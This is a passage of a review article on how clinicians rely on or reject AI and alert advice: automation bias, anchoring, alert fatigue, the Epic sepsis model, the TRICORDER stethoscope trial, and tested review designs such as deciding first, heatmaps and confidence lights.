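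Only half of the second group's cases contained errors, so the average understates the effect on those cases. If the errors didn't affect scores on the other three cases, they lowered scores on the affected cases by an average of about 28 points.

Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that every participant in the trial had taken the course, so the trial can't show that training doesn't work, though it is sometimes cited as evidence of this. Untrained physicians might have done even worse. The trial also had no group without AI advice, so, like the 2023 mammogram experiment, it compares wrong advice with right advice.

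A more basic objection is that the trial does not isolate the effect of automation. Physicians' scores would presumably also fall if they were given a misleading textbook page or advice from a confident but mistaken colleague, so the trial may only show that wrong information from any source leads to worse diagnoses.

A trial could settle the matter by giving some physicians a wrong recommendation labeled as an AI's, others the identical text labeled as a senior colleague's, and a third group no recommendation. If both labels did equal harm, the objection would be right. If the AI label did more harm, the difference would measure the harm that automation adds. The trial would also need correct recommendations under both labels, because physicians might trust one source more whether it was right or wrong, and that extra trust would help them when the recommendation was correct.

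Sánchez describes a study in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount whether the advice was attributed to an AI system or a human expert. This supports the objection. But the study didn't cover omission errors, and because the advice was the same under both labels, it couldn't test whether a chatbot's fluent, assured style makes its mistakes more persuasive than a colleague's. Sánchez considers this plausible but untested.

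Whether clinicians trust computers too much or trust all advice too much matters more to a hospital choosing a remedy than to a patient, who gets the wrong diagnosis either way. If staff accept wrong advice from colleagues just as readily, teaching them to be suspicious of computers would miss much of the problem. A faulty system can still affect more patients than a mistaken colleague, because it can give the same bad advice in every clinic that uses it.

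### Pathologists, anchoring and time pressure

Rosbach and colleagues measured both automation bias and anchoring in an experiment with 28 pathology experts, most with over 15 years' experience. The experts estimated what percentage of the cells in each of 20 tissue images were tumour cells. If a pathologist overestimates this percentage, the laboratory may run a genetic test on a sample with too little tumour DNA for the test to work, and wrongly report that a mutation is absent.

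The experts first estimated alone and then, two weeks later, repeated the task with an AI's estimate on screen. The AI was a working system, and the researchers did not plant its mistakes. It was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown.

Without the countdown, AI advice reduced the experts' average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points. But a laboratory also needs to know whether a sample is above the 25% needed for direct DNA sequencing, and here the results were worse. In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, an expert switched to the AI's side of the 25% threshold, which corrected an error in 29 cases and introduced one in 38. Those 38 negative consultations are about 7% of all assisted estimates, which is within the range that Goddard and colleagues found.

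Some of the 38 might have happened without the advice. Pathologists often differ over tumour percentages, and the same pathologist may estimate 23% one day and 27% two weeks later. The experiment had no second unaided round to measure how often this happens.

To measure anchoring, Rosbach and colleagues used the weight of advice:

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

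The weight an expert gives to the AI's advice is 0 if they ignore it and 1 if they adopt it completely. An expert who moves from 20% to 30% after seeing the AI's estimate of 40% has given it a weight of 0.5. In a statistical model of the experts' final estimates, the AI's figure had a weight of 0.44 and their own earlier estimate had a weight of 0.55.

Rosbach and colleagues call this a moderate anchoring effect, but they also cite research suggesting that a weight of about 0.5 is rational for honest, independent advice, since averaging two independent estimates is usually more accurate than using either one. The effect alone therefore isn't evidence of an error. Better evidence of bias is that the experts still moved towards the AI's figure when doing so made their estimates worse, although the effect was weaker.

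Time pressure did not make negative consultations more frequent, with 19 in each condition. They were further from the truth under the countdown, by an average of 27.8 points compared with 19.4 without it, but this difference could be chance because there were few cases and the results varied widely. There is stronger evidence that experts relied more on the AI when rushed. The average weight they gave its advice, on a version of the measure that always lies between 0 and 1, rose from 0.48 to 0.54. A countdown also doesn't closely reproduce the pressure in a busy laboratory, which comes from the number of cases still waiting.

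### Nurses who accepted half, dermatologists who barely moved

The results of two other experiments seem to differ on how serious the problem is. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, recruited 59 nurses and nine physicians through an online survey panel. Each participant judged 21 short cases with an AI diagnosis and recommendation. Ten of the recommendations were correct and 11 were deliberately wrong. Participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations (374 of 748) and rejected 16% of the correct ones (112 of 680), counting timeouts as rejections.

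Even before learning which recommendations were wrong, the clinicians trusted them about 0.8 points less than correct ones on a seven-point scale. They often accepted the wrong ones anyway. A hospital that surveys its staff about trust would therefore learn little about which recommendations they will accept.

Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found something close to the opposite. In their study, 223 dermatologists used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how likely each of 24 skin lesions was to be malignant. They then saw an AI's rating and could move the slider. They knew that the AI was about 80% accurate overall but not which five of its 24 ratings were wrong. The next table leaves out nine cases in which a dermatologist moved away from the AI's answer, and its "wrong" answers include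 sliders left near the middle.

| First answer | AI's advice | Final answer | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 82 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 487 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 543 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 139 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 1,245 |
| Right | Right | Right | 2,847 |

For these dermatologists, ignoring good advice was a much bigger problem than following bad advice. They kept their answer 86% of the time when they were right and the AI was wrong, but changed it only 10% of the time when they were wrong and the AI was right. Their accuracy rose from 64% to 65%, while adopting every AI rating would have given 79%.

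The table also shows how much the reported size of automation bias depends on the method. The 82 negative consultations are 1.5% of all 5,352 cases, but 14% of the 569 in which a correct first answer was followed by wrong advice. The pathologists' 7% is a share of all cases, so it should be compared with the 1.5%. If Küper and colleagues had recorded only final answers, they would have found the dermatologists wrong or undecided in 56% of the cases with wrong advice (625 of 1,115), although almost all of those answers were already wrong before the AI's advice appeared.

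Choudhury and colleagues recorded only final decisions. Their 50% figure therefore includes an unknown number of cases that the nurses would have got wrong without the advice, so it doesn't measure how often the advice overturned sound judgement.

But some of the difference between the two groups is probably real. The dermatologists were specialists doing their ordinary work, while most of the other group were nurses judging diagnoses, which is usually a doctor's job. The dermatologists also gave their own answer moments before they saw the AI's, so changing it meant admitting a mistake. Hospitals could impose that order deliberately, and researchers have tested such remedies separately.

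### Do the results carry over to practice?

The AI in these experiments was wrong unusually often. It erred in 30% of the main set of mammograms, in half of the second group's cases in the Pakistani trial and in 52% of the nurses' cases. Researchers use high error rates because a study with one error per thousand cases would need a huge number of cases to measure automation bias. Sánchez notes that the AI in the 2023 mammogram experiment had a far higher error rate than systems in clinical use.

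High error rates can arise naturally. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) gave radiographers and students feedback from software that had performed well on its developers' test images. On X-rays from an Australian hospital, the software was right in only 12 of 21 examinations. Its feedback generally improved the participants' accuracy, but not when the feedback was wrong. A hospital that installs a system trained elsewhere could see a similar drop in the system's accuracy.

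Automation bias does less total harm when the system is reliable. A radiologist who accepts half of all wrong suggestions will accept 150 per 1,000 cases from an AI that errs 30% of the time, and ten from one that errs 2% of the time. But the radiologist may accept more than half of the reliable AI's errors, because people become complacent with reliable systems and are worse at finding things that seldom occur. Jeremy Wolfe, who studies visual search at Harvard, told Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that readers miss a larger share of cancers as cancer becomes rarer. He put the cancer rate in North American screening at about 0.4%, whereas 40 of the 60 cases in the eye-tracking experiment were cancers. The experiments therefore probably exaggerate how often automation bias harms a patient, and may understate how likely a reviewer is to miss any particular error.

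Using test cases could distort the results in either direction. Participants may take less care than they would with a patient, because a wrong answer in an online survey hurts nobody. They also can't examine anyone or order another test, which is how a doctor would often discover that the advice was wrong. On the other hand, they have fewer interruptions than they would on a ward.

Some evidence that clinicians accept wrong automated advice comes from real patients. Electrocardiogram machines have long printed an automated interpretation of the heart's rhythm. In one study described in *Black Box Warning*, clinicians accepted incorrect automated diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. In 10%, patients received unnecessary rhythm drugs or blood thinners, which can cause dangerous bleeding. The software was much simpler than today's, but the clinicians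 had the tracing in front of them and could have read it themselves.

### What experience protects against

Experienced clinicians resist wrong advice better, at least when the advice is in plain view. In the 2023 mammogram experiment, the very experienced radiologists averaged more than 15 years in practice, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*. When the suggestion was wrong, they were right more than twice as often as the novices, but they still got more than half of those cases wrong. They were also much less likely than the novices to follow a suggestion that made a mammogram look more suspicious than it was.

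In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied 21 clinicians who assessed children's records for autism. When the software's suggestion was wrong, clinicians still in training were never right, while those who had finished training were right 67% of the time. These percentages are very uncertain because only about ten decisions involved wrong suggestions.

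Part of this protection comes from relying less on AI in general. The more experienced pathologists and dermatologists gave the AI's advice less weight, whether it was good or bad. Beginners have more to gain when the AI is right. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* cites a Taiwanese study in which the most junior readers improved most with AI, and concludes that the benefit and the risk fall on the same people. Weaker evidence suggests that experience also helps people tell good advice from bad. In an exploratory analysis by Choudhury and colleagues, participants with more than ten years' experience showed a wider gap in trust between correct and wrong recommendations.

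Experience gave much less protection against omission errors. The screening readers whose sensitivity fell to 39% had a median of 14 years of experience. A missing prompt, unlike a wrong suggestion, gives an expert nothing to disagree with and no sign that there is anything to decide.

Clinicians also can't count on feeling unsure when they are about to make a mistake. In the autism study, confidence was high whether the software was right or wrong. The pathologists were more confident with AI than without it, and the more confident they felt while using it, the more they relied on it.

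Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether 105 physicians, who had practised for an average of 13 years, would learn an AI system's faults by using it. For each of 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease, the physicians decided whether to give an experimental drug and then saw the outcome. The AI had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and the other half as having low sensitivity. The labels were meaningless, because in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it.

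The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled "highly sensitive" and 56% of the others. They later rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, although the correct rating for both was 50. The same researchers had earlier found this pattern in anonymous internet users with no medical training. It was reasonable for the physicians to follow the labels at first, since they had no other information, but doing so kept them from finding out that the labels were wrong. A physician who treats 27 of 30 "highly sensitive" patients sees only three go without the drug, which is too few to show how many would have recovered anyway.

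## Rejecting good advice: alert fatigue and distrust

Under-reliance, which means rejecting or ignoring correct advice, can be as common as automation bias. Both the Kenyan clinical officers and the dermatologists who rated skin lesions often did not follow good advice.

Under-reliance has at least three causes. Alert fatigue sets in when clinicians see so many false or trivial warnings that they stop giving any of them proper attention. Clinicians who distrust algorithms read the advice but give it too little weight because software produced it. Non-use occurs when a tool fits the work so badly that clinicians never see its advice.

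Suppose the lisinopril patient's record did list spironolactone, and the system warned about the combination. One doctor closes the warning unread because the last forty were trivial. Another reads it and decides that the software doesn't account for the patient's circumstances. A third never sees it, because the system needs a separate login and the clinic is running late. The patient gets the tablets in all three cases, but fewer warnings would help only the first doctor.

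### What an override rate can't show

Hospitals can easily count how often clinicians dismiss alerts, but a high rate does not necessarily mean that clinicians rely on the system too little. Suppose a system with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% monitors 1,000 patients, 20 of whom have the condition it looks for. It would produce 16 true alerts and 98 false ones, so a clinician who judged every alert correctly would dismiss about 86% of them.

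| How the clinician handles the 114 alerts | Override rate | True alerts acted on | Overrides that were appropriate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges every alert correctly | 86% | 16 of 16 | 100% |
| Dismisses 86% at random | 86% | about 2 of 16 | 86% |
| Dismisses all of them unread | 100% | 0 of 16 | 86% |

The first two clinicians have the same override rate, although one of them misses 14 sick patients whom the system had found.

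The last column shows that even a more careful measure, the share of overrides that were appropriate, can mislead. The clinician who reads none of the alerts still scores 86%, because 86% of the alerts were false. A score is evidence of good judgement only if it exceeds the share of alerts that were false.

### How researchers judge an override

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of medication alerts and described how researchers usually judge whether an override was appropriate. They first write criteria for each type of alert, based on guidelines and earlier publications. A pharmacist or physician then reads the patient's chart and checks the prescriber's reason for the override. The most common reason is "will monitor". For the lisinopril patient, the reviewer might accept that reason if the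 doctor had also ordered a potassium test, and reject it if nobody had.

Reviewers agreed closely in the studies that measured agreement, with kappa values from 0.79 to 0.97 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). Reviewers therefore applied each study's criteria consistently, but the criteria may still have been wrong, and two hospitals might choose different ones.

*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, an older study of primary care practices in the United States, found that prescribers accepted 40% of 24,849 warnings about drug interactions. The researchers judged 338 of the 496 overrides they examined (68.2%) to be appropriate. The rest exposed patients to risks such as a sharp fall in blood pressure or heart damage.

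If those proportions held for all the alerts, out of every 100, prescribers accepted 40, rightly dismissed 41 and wrongly dismissed 19. But the researchers took their sample from the 62 prescribers who overrode most often, so the true share of wrong dismissals may differ. The sample also included only overrides, so the figures don't show how many of the 40 acceptances were right.

### Overrides of medication alerts

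Clinicians override most drug-drug interaction alerts. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) pooled the available studies and found an average override rate of 79.8%, with a range of 55.4% to 95.7%. Researchers judged anywhere from 3.2% to over 90% of overrides inappropriate, depending on the study, which is too wide a range for an average to be useful. Only five of the 44 studies examined patient outcomes.

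Some of that variation comes from the type of alert, as the ranges in Poly and colleagues' review show.

| Alert | Share overridden | Share of overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46% to 95% | 63% to 100% |
| Drug interaction | 56% to 96% | 0% to 95% |
| Dose | 82% to 97% | 44% to 89% |

Prescribers usually have good reason to override an allergy alert, often because the patient has already taken the drug without a reaction. A hospital could therefore remove many allergy alerts at little risk. Deciding which drug interaction alerts to remove is harder, because some studies found nearly all overrides of these alerts appropriate and others found none appropriate.

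Even when clinicians wrongly dismiss many alerts, fatigue may not be the reason. In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) found that only one of 22 systematic reviews stated how to measure alert fatigue, and it used the number of alerts as a proxy. They suggest comparing dismissal rates across types of alert instead. Clinicians who are too fatigued to read alerts can be expected to dismiss every type at a similarly high rate. If they wrongly dismiss one type more often than others, they may be misjudging that risk, and stating its severity more clearly may help more than reducing the number of alerts.

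At one specialist hospital, the response to an alert depended heavily on its level. According to *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, 96.9% of mandatory alerts led to an intercepted prescription, compared with 54.2% of warnings and 1% of reminders. The hospital's overall rate was about 33%, which is not close to the rate for any of the three levels. The rate for mandatory alerts may also be high more because prescribers had to comply than because they agreed.

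Whether dismissing alerts harms patients depends on how dangerous the drug combinations are. Baysari, Li and colleagues, in *The impact of drug-drug interaction alerts on drug-drug interactions and patient harms*, reviewed over 2,000 charts from five Australian hospitals before and after the hospitals introduced electronic records. Only two of the hospitals switched on interaction alerts. Of 37,229 potential interactions, 200 (0.5%) harmed a patient, and adding alerts did not significantly change the rate of harm. Alerting clinicians to every potential interaction would therefore flag roughly 185 harmless combinations for each harmful one.

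Medication alerts as a whole have a better record. AHRQ's *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events* found moderately strong evidence that they reduce medication errors, even though clinicians often override them, and weaker evidence that they prevent harm from drugs. Alerts seem to work better when they are selective. AONL's *Tailored ICU alerts lead to decrease in high-risk DDIs* reports that, in a randomised trial in nine intensive care units, restricting alerts to high-risk drug combinations reduced how often patients received those combinations by 12%.

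### The Epic sepsis model

Clinicians are sometimes right to dismiss most of a system's alerts. The best-known example is a sepsis score from Epic, whose electronic records many US hospitals use. In 2021 a University of Michigan team published an evaluation of the score, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. At the threshold the team examined, the model flagged 18% of hospital stays but missed 67% of patients with sepsis, and only about 12% of its flags were correct.

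Epic had reported better results. In Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the Michigan researchers attributed the difference to how each side defined sepsis and its onset. Epic had used billing codes, which the researcher considered too imprecise to be useful to hospitals or patients.

Later studies confirmed that the model's accuracy varied greatly between hospitals. They usually measured accuracy by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), the chance that a patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a patient without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the first version's results ranged from 0.47 to 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic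 Clinical Decision Support* found that Epic's models generally did worse in outside tests than in the company's own, and TechTarget gives the review's average for the sepsis model as 0.65.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that the company replaced a fixed-weight formula with a model that each hospital trains on its own patients, and adopted the Sepsis-3 consensus definition, the current clinical standard. The new version is much more accurate, with AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.92 in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, a 2026 study of 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems.

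Yet the same study found that the positive predictive value was still low and the alert burden still high. The earlier example of 1,000 patients shows how this can happen. Its sensitivity of 80% and specificity of 90% correspond to an AUROC of about 0.93, if the scores of patients with and without the condition follow bell curves of equal width. That is slightly better than the updated model's best result, but 86% of the alerts are still false because only 2% of the patients have the condition.

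On the same assumption, a hospital that raises the threshold until specificity reaches 98% cuts the false alerts from 98 to about 20, but sensitivity falls from 80% to about 53%. The system now flags between 10 and 11 of the 20 patients instead of 16. This is an improvement if staff responded to fewer than about two-thirds of the true alerts before and respond to all of them now. A hospital therefore has to know how its staff respond as the number of alerts changes in order to choose a threshold well.

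### Distrust among experts

Clinicians also reject good advice that they have read and considered. Researchers call distrust of more accurate algorithms "algorithm aversion." In a *JAMA* essay, Emanuel and his co-authors cite evidence that about 75% of studies on the subject find it and that it is strongest among highly trained experts, according to Medical Economics.

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues had professional radiologists read chest X-rays with or without an AI's predictions, and with or without the patient's clinical history. The history improved their diagnoses, but the AI's predictions did not consistently do so, partly because the radiologists gave them too little weight compared with their own reading.

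The radiologists also treated the AI's opinion as if it were independent of theirs, although both came from the same image. Suppose half of the patients have a disease, and a radiologist and an AI each put one patient's chance of having it at 70%. The combined chance would be about 84% if their evidence were independent, but it should stay near 70% if both estimates rest on the same faint shadow. A radiologist who makes both mistakes will be too slow to change a diagnosis when the AI disagrees, and may still become too confident when it agrees.

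Doctors who give an AI's advice too little weight might discount a colleague's second opinion just as heavily, so they don't necessarily distrust algorithms in particular. Neither the radiologists nor the dermatologists received a colleague's opinion for comparison. The distinction matters for the remedy, because evidence of an AI's accuracy might persuade a doctor who distrusts software but would be less likely to persuade one who discounts everyone's advice. Distrust can also be a reasonable response to past performance. A nurse who has worked with the first Epic model has good reason to doubt the second, even though it is better.

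### Tools that go unused

Advice can't help if clinicians never ask for it. The clearest evidence comes from TRICORDER, a trial of an AI stethoscope in UK general practice. A doctor holds the device, which is about the size of a playing card, to the patient's chest for 15 seconds while it records the heart's sounds and electrical activity. Software then reports whether it has detected signs of heart failure, atrial fibrillation or heart valve disease.

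Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026), in *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, randomly assigned 96 practices to receive an AI stethoscope and training, and 109 to continue usual care. The main outcome was the rate of new heart failure diagnoses among all registered patients, including those never examined with the device. After 12 months, the rate in the practices with the device was 94% of the rate in the others (uncertainty range 86% to 102%). Hinze, in *Use of AI-enabled stethoscopes in primary care examined*, reports that diagnoses of atrial fibrillation and valve disease did not rise significantly either.

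Low use is one explanation. The British Heart Foundation's *AI stethoscope can detect three heart conditions in 15 seconds* reports that 70% of the practices had stopped using the device or were using it infrequently after 12 months. In *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*, Kelshiker told Medcalf that the device added steps to appointments and did not connect well with electronic records. False alarms may also have discouraged use, since two-thirds of the patients flagged for heart failure did not have it, although that proportion is low by the standards of the sepsis alerts.

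The researchers found that patients whom doctors had examined with the device had 2.33 times as many heart failure diagnoses as similar patients in the other practices. The biostatistician Thomas Lumley, in StatsChat's *Waiting for the details* (2026), points out that this comparison is no longer randomised. Doctors chose whom to examine, and the analysis could include only about half of those patients.

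The trial's numbers suggest that the device did not cause the whole difference. The 12,725 examinations covered at most 1.8% of the patients in the practices that had it. These patients had symptoms such as breathlessness, so they might have been five times as likely as the average patient to receive a heart failure diagnosis even without the device. If the device had multiplied that likelihood by 2.33, diagnoses across those practices would have risen by about 12%, well above the 2% at the top of the uncertainty range. This estimate is rough, partly because doctors spread the examinations over the year, but it suggests that many of the extra diagnoses came from examining people who already seemed ill. TRICORDER is therefore good evidence that supplying this device does not raise detection, but we can infer little from it about what would happen if doctors used the device consistently.

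In *Implementation and Evaluation of the Stroke Triage App Among Paramedics*, paramedics rated an app for assessing possible strokes as acceptable, but their use of it fell after an early peak. They saw suspected strokes too rarely to get into the habit of using the app, and experienced paramedics considered it an extra step in an emergency.

Override logs don't show when clinicians leave a tool unused. If one doctor in a practice uses the stethoscope and accepts every result while nine leave it in a drawer, the recorded override rate is zero. To measure non-use, a practice also has to count how many eligible patients the tool was used on.

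### Appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice. Measuring it takes two rates, because a clinician who accepts everything or rejects everything scores 100% on one without using any judgement, but 0% on the other. In Choudhury and colleagues' experiment, nurses and physicians accepted 84% of right advice and rejected 50% of wrong advice. In the review inequality, the first rate is 1 − f and the second is h.

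Measures against automation bias can easily improve one override rate while worsening the other. Suppose a hospital campaign warns staff to be more suspicious of AI, and the earlier reviewer, who overrides 40% of wrong recommendations and 4% of right ones, becomes more suspicious but no better at telling good advice from bad. On the bell-curve assumption, if h rises to 60%, f also rises, to about 11%.

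| Per 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong | Before the warning | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
| AI errors corrected | 20 | 30 |
| Right recommendations overturned | 38 | 101 |
| Total errors after review | 68 | 121 |

A hospital that counted only the errors its staff caught would see a 50% improvement. The campaign prevents ten missed errors but causes staff to overturn 63 good recommendations. It could still be worthwhile if missing an error does more than about six times as much harm as overturning a good recommendation. A measure that helps the reviewer distinguish good advice from bad, such as showing the missing potassium result, can improve both rates at once.

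Ray and colleagues propose tracking the share of alerts that clinicians accepted or overrode appropriately. They would treat a large, lasting fall from baseline as a sign of fatigue, after allowing for other causes such as a busy winter. Nobody has yet tested whether such a fall reliably identifies fatigue. This share can also hide a problem when most alerts are false. In the example of 1,000 patients, the clinician who dismissed every alert unread would have responded appropriately 86% of the time, so a hospital would need to report separately how many of the 16 true alerts led to action.

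## Ways of organising review that have been tested

Warning staff about automation bias makes them override more recommendations but doesn't help them identify the wrong ones. A practice could instead change how its doctors review recommendations, such as those for lisinopril renewals. It could have the doctor decide before seeing the recommendation, show the reasons behind it, or mark doubtful recommendations with a red light or hide them. It could also have the software check the doctor's decisions instead. Researchers have tested all of these arrangements with clinicians, mostly on written or recorded cases, and few have clearly helped them catch an AI's errors.

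### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

A doctor who commits to an answer before seeing the AI's can't anchor on the AI's answer, and will notice if the two differ. Requiring this step is a form of what psychologists call "cognitive forcing". Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, found that such steps can reduce overreliance on AI. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which physicians deferred more to an AI if they saw its suggestion before forming their own judgement. But deferring less improves accuracy only if clinicians reject the recommendations that are wrong.

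In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested decide-first review on a system that gradually failed. Thirty practising physicians and 18 final-year medical students classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half saw the AI's recommendation before answering, while the others classified each sound first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves, but told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. The AI was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the next ten and none of the last ten. In the last ten, the sound and the picture on the screen also came from different recordings, which was another clue that something was wrong.

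Average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last, where every AI recommendation was wrong. In that last block, the decide-first group got 52% right and the group that saw the AI's answer first got 65%. Because there were only two possible answers, these figures are also the shares of wrong recommendations that each group rejected (h in the review inequality).

The 13-point gap is uncertain, because each group had only 24 people and their scores varied widely. A rough calculation from the published figures puts the gap anywhere from 2 points in favour of deciding first to 27 points against. The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that deciding first didn't help, but only weak evidence that it did harm.

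The decide-first group's initial answers stayed about equally accurate throughout, so tiredness doesn't explain the decline. Participants abandoned initial answers that were correct. Their confidence in their initial answers also fell, sooner than their trust in the AI did. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led participants to doubt themselves when they should have doubted the system.

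Participants were sensible to defer to the AI, given what they had been told. Suppose a participant is right 80% of the time unaided and their errors are independent of the AI's. If the AI is 96% accurate, it is right in 86% of their disagreements. Participants were mistaken, however, to keep believing the 96% figure. On the same assumptions, a participant would disagree with the AI on about a quarter of the recordings in the first block and four-fifths in the last. Yet only six of the 48 participants mentioned a decline unprompted, and 18 reported one when asked directly.

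Software could easily have counted those disagreements. Decide-first review records the clinician's unaided answer beside each recommendation, so a hospital can see disagreement rising across all its clinicians even if no individual notices it. That alone may justify the design, at least on a sample of cases.

Deciding before seeing the AI's answer may not have the same effect in every setting. The dermatologists who rated skin lesions also answered first but seldom deferred to the AI, perhaps because they had more reason to trust their own judgement over the system's.

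### Showing the AI's reasons

Explaining an AI's advice could help clinicians reject it when the reasoning behind it is bad. Regulators have hoped for this, and the US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make their models' logic as transparent as possible. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a 2023 trial published in *JAMA* that tested the idea on 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

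The participants judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was causing patients' breathing failure. Some of the AI ratings came from models that the researchers had deliberately biased, including one that rated pneumonia as likely in any patient aged 80 or over. Half the participants also saw a heatmap, which colours the parts of the X-ray that most influenced the model. For the biased model, the heatmap coloured features unrelated to pneumonia, such as low bone density. Without AI, clinicians were 73% accurate. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* gives the other results.

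| Model | Accuracy with rating only | Accuracy with rating and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11 points, and the heatmap recovered about two of them, a difference that could be due to chance. Sarah Jabbour, who led the trial, said that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate. Two-thirds of the participants didn't know that an AI could be systematically biased by patients' demographics, so a heatmap highlighting the collarbone may have meant little to them. Heatmaps also add little when the AI's advice is sound. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes 35 neurosurgeons whose accuracy on brain scans rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI, and to 88.5% when a heatmap was added.

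Language models can explain their diagnoses in words, which clinicians may find easier to check. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each. One group worked without AI. The others received GPT-4's diagnosis on its own, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The ranges in the next table reflect whether the AI's explanation was correct.

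| Format | AI's top answer was right | Radiologists followed right advice | Radiologists followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Ranked list | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

Radiologists who saw the AI's step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 points higher than those without AI and 7.2 points higher than those who saw only a diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify the AI's errors. The table supports this only in comparison with the ranked list, because radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with no explanation.

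Part of the 7.2 points also comes from the AI being right on one more case in 20 when it reasoned step by step, which could account for up to five points. When the researchers looked only at cases where the AI's correctness was the same in every format, the reasoning had no significant advantage. They point out that this excludes the cases where AI help made the most difference. A statistical model that adjusted for the AI's correctness still favoured the reasoning. It is therefore unsettled whether the reasoning helps more than a bare diagnosis.

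The harm from the ranked list is clearer. It is also surprising, because doctors learn to consider several diagnoses to avoid fixing on one. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options make the list look complete, so radiologists stop thinking of others. But in three of the seven cases where the top answer was wrong, the right one was further down the list.

Explanations of this kind justify an answer using the facts in the record, so they can't reveal that the lisinopril patient's record is incomplete. A recommendation could state what would change it, for example "renew unless another doctor has added a drug that raises potassium". *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested plans of roughly this form with 250 physicians. The physicians' own plans were scored out of 100 for how fully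 they met each case's clinical requirements, and averaged 53 unaided, 61 with a reference search and 66 with the AI. The study didn't measure whether physicians caught wrong advice, but this is the only format here that directs a reviewer to information outside the record.

### Marking doubtful advice

A confidence signal tells the reviewer which recommendations deserve more attention. In principle it can raise h without raising f.

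*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) followed up the earlier Pakistani trial, in which physicians trained to use AI scored 14 points lower when some of the advice was wrong. This time, 72 physicians with AI training worked through six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the researchers put serious errors into the advice for three of the cases. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a traffic light beside each recommendation.

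According to the trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, three language models rated their confidence in each recommendation, and the average rating determined its colour. Red meant the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange meant it was above that but below 100%, and green meant all three models gave a rating of 100%.

Qazi and colleagues report that physicians who saw the signals scored 7.6 points higher on average (uncertainty range 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole benefit came from the three cases with errors, it was about 15 points on each. This is the most encouraging result for any change in how clinicians see an AI's advice. However, the score combines cases with right and wrong advice, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from rejecting errors. The trial also tested both signals together, so the light may not account for the whole gain.

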